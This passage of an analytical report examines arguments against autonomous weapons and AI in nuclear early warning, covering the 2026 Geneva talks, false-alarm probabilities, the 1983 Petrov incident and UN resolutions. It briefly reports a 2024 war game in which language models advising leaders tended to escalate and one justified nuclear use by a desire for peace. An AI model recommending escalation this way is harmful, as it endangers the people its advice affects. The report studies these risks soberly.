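ICRAC, an association of academics and other experts, was founded in 2009 and helped to found the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Tamburrini belongs to it and also sits on USPID's scientific board, according to a biography from Nexa, a research centre in Turin. Latella's membership cannot be confirmed, as ICRAC's list of members in September 2025 included Tamburrini and Amoroso but not him.

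In its mission statement, ICRAC calls for talks on an arms control regime that would consider:

- a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems
- limits on the range, weapons and deployment of remotely controlled systems
- a ban on nuclear weapons aboard any unmanned system
- a ban on robot weapons in space

It also wants the talks to consider whether such systems make armed conflict more likely. These demands go well beyond the chapter's technical case. Poisoned data and misread photographs are reasons to keep a person in charge of targeting, but they have little bearing on how far a drone under human control should be able to fly.

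### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main forum for a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. They met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 November 2026.

Support for new rules was broad beforehand. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Brazil, Ireland and five other countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years. Italy was among 50 states that asked for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian article, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons*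 (2026). Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Russia and the United States opposed such a mandate. The United States largely prefers to let each country impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, describes how the text shrank. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning it still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer included a commitment to a treaty. Russia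 reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

The countries agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, without deciding whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Elke Schwarz, a vice-chair of ICRAC, called it a "damp squib". Schwarz's description seems more accurate, since the talks can continue for two years and any member can still veto the result.

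Løvold thinks that countries serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention, as a group of states did with landmines. After the convention produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, they negotiated a full ban within a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left because they fear Russia. Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count landmines, but a software update may be the only difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't.

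### The duties of scientists

Latella's appeal to computer scientists to join the nuclear debate resembles one that the physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi makes to natural and social scientists in the preface to Farruggia. Parisi writes that they have a great responsibility to explain autonomous weapons to a public watching their arrival with resignation. He believes a treaty is still possible.

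In their 2023 chapter, Latella and colleagues challenge the influential US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 final report, the commission wanted the Defense Department to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and warned that defending against AI-equipped enemies without AI was "an invitation to disaster". Latella and colleagues answer that AI's weaknesses add to uncertainty in a crisis, and call for discussion of the risks and governance of military AI as well as its benefits.

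The answer is incomplete because the commission's argument was about competition, and an unreliable weapon can still beat an opponent with nothing as fast. The commission also opposed a worldwide ban, partly because nobody could verify that rivals were obeying it. Proof that learned systems are fragile gives a country reason to test its own weapons more rigorously, but only a credible agreement would remove its worry about other countries' weapons.

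Latella and colleagues cite three senior computer scientists on how to build reliable systems: David Parnas, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, and Peter Neumann, who has catalogued computer failures for decades. They also reject the idea, which they say is common even among scientists, that enough data and computing power can replace an understanding of causes. AI has since solved many scientific and mathematical problems that people did not know how to solve. Their objection has little force where a proof checker can confirm the answer, but no such checker exists for deciding whether a person in a photograph is a legitimate target.

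Parnas had faced the question of a scientist's duty himself. In 1985 he resigned from a panel that paid him $1,000 a day to advise the Pentagon on software for President Reagan's planned missile shield. He resigned partly because nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work.

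## AI in nuclear early warning and command

Early warning is the part of NC3 that uses radars, satellites and computers to detect and assess a possible missile attack. Leaders could conclude from a machine-learning program's output that they had only minutes to respond, even though the program would not launch anything itself. Latella's colleagues have made most of the detailed case against using AI this way.

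Latella has published only brief remarks on this subject. In the conclusion to their 2023 chapter, he and his colleagues link the uncertainty that AI would add in a crisis to the risk of escalation or of nuclear war by mistake, but they do not discuss how AI would work in a warning system. In his pages on nuclear weapons in the 2025 report by Battistelli and colleagues, he discusses the doubts that cyber attacks create about early warning but does not mention AI. His 2026 talk with Tamburrini at the Lincei was to cover both subjects.

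Tamburrini made the fuller argument alone, presenting it at USPID's Castiglioncello conference in October 2022 and publishing it the next year as a chapter in the proceedings (Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*). In 2025, at the invitation of the General Assembly, USPID sent the UN Secretary-General its views on military AI. Forti was national secretary by then. The submission was made on the association's behalf and lists no individual author, but its passage on early warning closely follows Tamburrini's chapter.

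### The case for using AI

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 that AI assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors, partly to weed out false detections. It also wanted only humans to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Supporters of using AI in early warning hope that it will make fewer errors and work faster, which would give leaders more time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less, so even a few extra minutes would help.

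Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, three American defence analysts, argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation, properly used, could make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give decision-makers more time in a crisis. They also warned that a country afraid of losing its ability to retaliate may accept riskier forms of automation. In 2025, Marion Messmer of Chatham House saw benefits in limited uses of AI.

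Alice Saltini, a specialist in nuclear policy, writes in her chapter for Battistelli and colleagues that the software in Cold War command systems followed fixed rules and was unreliable when it received inputs nobody had foreseen. Machine learning can combine satellite, radar and intercepted radio data and find patterns that are hard to write down as rules. Whether this is safe depends on the model's limits, its task, and the human supervision and backup systems around it. A failure in a model that reports incoming missiles can do far more harm than a failure in one that plans maintenance. Saltini's 2025 policy brief for the European Leadership Network, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, adds that many of the risks and benefits come from the same technical features.

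The US military has adopted AI quickly. In February 2022 GAO reported that the Pentagon was only starting to explore deep neural networks and had none in use. Tamburrini called this finding "seemingly prudential" in *Nuclear weapons and the militarization of AI* (2022), the slides for his Castiglioncello talk. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. Daryl Kimball quotes this in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

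That mission includes much more than early warning, and the commander spoke only of analysing "vast data streams". It is not publicly known whether a machine-learning model helps to judge if an attack is under way. Saltini acknowledges that researchers have to infer what they can from officials' remarks and contractors' announcements.

### USPID's reply

USPID points out that AI outputs are probabilistic, so a model will sometimes report an attack that is not happening. Even a rare mistake could be catastrophic, so people would have to check the model's outputs. USPID expects these checks to use up the time AI was supposed to save, because the model is opaque and trained mostly on simulated data.

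A lack of training data is a bigger problem for some tasks than for others. Tamburrini points out that a model needs many examples of launches and non-launches, and that nuclear launches are scarce. Early-warning satellites can still record a few hundred real launches a year, from space rockets and missile tests, for use in training. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers have to simulate one, and the model may learn patterns that exist only in the simulation.

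It is less clear whether AI would give leaders more time. If it cuts an assessment from five minutes to one, leaders gain four minutes, minus the time spent checking the result. An operator could easily spend those four minutes trying to work out why the model raised the alarm. Software that explains a model's decisions may not help, because it can also be wrong. Tamburrini's slides describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a photograph of a truck. The classifier still labelled it correctly, but the explanation now pointed to the cloudy sky as the reason.

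An operator could instead check for the missiles with another sensor, which doesn't require understanding the model's reasoning. AI can't speed up this check much, since a ground radar can detect a distant missile only after it rises above the horizon. Leaders might still save some time by starting to confer while they wait for the radar. USPID gives good reasons to think that AI would save less time than its processing speed suggests, but does not show that it would save none.

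USPID's point about rare mistakes would also count against warning systems without machine learning, which have raised false alarms too. A fair test would compare the errors of a system that uses AI with those of the same system without it. USPID makes no such comparison, and the secrecy around these systems would make one difficult.

It also objects that nobody can ensure the models share human values. This matters less for a program that classifies infrared signals than for one that recommends how to respond. Saltini cites a 2024 war game in which five language models tended to escalate, and one model's stated reason for using nuclear weapons was a desire for peace. Those models are now far out of date, but the experiment concerned advice to leaders, where a system's goals matter.

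Tamburrini and Saltini both worry about how people treat a machine's output. Tamburrini describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over a person's conflicting judgment, which has contributed to civilian and military accidents. Saltini adds that operators may instead reject whatever the machine recommends. Either habit would distort a decision even if the software worked perfectly.

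### How often an alarm would be real

The real error rates are secret, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a warning system assesses its data once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million assessments. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system produces about 0.53 false alarms a year, or one every two years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system detects 99 percent of attacks. It then produces 0.00099 true alarms a year, and the proportion of its alarms that are real is:

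0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.5256) ≈ 0.002

Only about 0.2 percent of alarms are real, even though the system gives a false alarm just once in a million minutes without an attack. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, still only about 2 percent of alarms would be real.

A second sensor helps far more, provided it fails independently of the first. Suppose it also detects 99 percent of attacks but wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000. Confirmed false alarms then occur about once in 1,900 years, and a confirmed alarm is real about 65 percent of the time.

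This gain disappears quickly if something can fool both sensors at once:

| False alarms whose cause fools both sensors | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 2% |
| All | 0.2% |

AI could create such common causes. If one model interprets the data from both sensors, or two models have learned from the same simulated attacks, the same blind spot may affect both. Combining the data in one model may well reduce errors, as the US commission hoped, but leaders would then have one assessment instead of two. It would be safer to let each sensor raise its own alarm through separate software and to use a combined model only as an extra check.

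Fear can also make leaders badly misjudge an alarm, even if they know exactly how often their equipment fails. If they put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will think a single alarm from the first sensor is about 87 percent likely to be real, but the correct figure is about 6 percent.

It is also hard to find out how often the system fails. As a rule of thumb, after *n* assessments without a false alarm, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need three million assessments without a false alarm, which would take nearly six years at one a minute. To show that false alarms come less than once a century, they would need 300 years without one. Simulations run faster, but their value depends on the quality of the simulated attacks. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo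 Strigini discussed the limits of testing critical software in *The Risks of Software* (1992), which Latella lists among his references. Any warning system is hard to test this way, but engineers can at least inspect the rules in conventional software.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Tamburrini's historical example is a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983, when the satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Its sensors had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the heat of missile engines. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. He explained years later that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected no missiles.

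Tamburrini thinks Petrov showed the kind of common sense that AI lacks. That claim now looks weak, since a current language model could easily point out that five missiles would be an odd way to start a nuclear war. But it might be wrong to rely on that reasoning. Petrov was assuming that the Americans would launch everything at once, and a real attack could begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

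Oko did not use machine learning, so the incident is evidence about automated warning in general. A learned model might have recognised the reflections if it had been trained on enough examples, but this alignment of sun, clouds and satellite was rare and the system had not been running for long. The radars were a better safeguard because sunlight on clouds could not trigger them. Soviet engineers later dealt with the problem by checking the satellites against one in a different orbit.

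Tamburrini also writes that Petrov's conclusion saved humanity from nuclear war, but no one knows whether it did. Petrov could not order a launch. His job was to report to his superiors, who might also have doubted the alarm.

### Submarines and the pressure to act on a warning

Much of a government's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack comes from submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which are hard to find. Tamburrini describes unmanned vessels that might make them easier to find. The US Navy's Sea Hunter, for example, is meant to follow submarines for up to three months. He cites a 2020 study from the Australian National University, according to which the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s.

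That forecast extends thirty years ahead, and submarine designers will respond to the new sensors. But if submarines do become easier to find, leaders will have more reason to launch before incoming missiles land, and a false alarm will be more dangerous. Horowitz and his co-authors also expect countries in this situation to accept riskier automation.

Tamburrini mentions two other ways AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence. Faked videos of leaders might make their threats less credible, or make the leaders seem irrational. Autonomous weapons might give one side such an advantage in a conventional war that the other threatens to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. In his slides, he adds that a third party could use AI to fake an attack and draw two nuclear powers into a conflict.

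### What USPID recommends

USPID makes four recommendations:

1. Discuss AI in NC3 within the framework of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and in high-level forums such as the summits on responsible military AI.
2. Develop lasting international dialogue, good practices and confidence-building measures on the risks of AI in warfare.
3. Support a detailed inquiry into actual and potential military uses of AI, and the situations in which they seriously threaten peace, stability or humanitarian law.
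4. Investigate whether those uses call for international regulations or prohibitions.

USPID warns of existential consequences, but its four requests are modest and do not include a ban or a pause on AI in early warning. The inquiry may be the most useful of the four because outsiders know little about what is already in use, but it would need the cooperation of governments that keep such details secret.

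### Pledges of human control

According to Saltini, four nuclear powers (China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States) have formally promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom made a broader promise, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States used similar words in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

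The difference matters for early warning because a president who orders a launch after a model wrongly reports an attack has still kept the promise that Biden and Xi made. The broader wording also requires a person to take part in the warning process, since that process informs the decision. It does not rule out AI in that process or specify how much the person must understand. Saltini also notes that nobody has an effective way to verify any of these promises.

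On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish policies to that effect and put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani explain the states' reasons in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States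 objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for command systems. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside those systems.

The objection about benefits has some basis, since the resolution mentions benefits for disarmament and verification but none for early warning. Still, France and the United Kingdom voted against a text that quotes their own policy with approval, which suggests that they are willing to promise human control but don't want other countries to define it.

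The Assembly also adopted a wider resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported. The United States supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, warning of "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The NPT, where USPID most wanted the discussion, has produced less. Its members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document, for the third review conference in a row (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). The immediate cause was apparently an American demand to mention Iran's nuclear programme (Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*,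 2026).

Agreement on the final draft would not have helped USPID's cause much. Rauf (2026) compared the drafts in *The Bomb Wins Again* and found that the final one no longer mentioned AI in nuclear command. Only Russia had opposed that language in earlier drafts.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could raise the risks, and called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).
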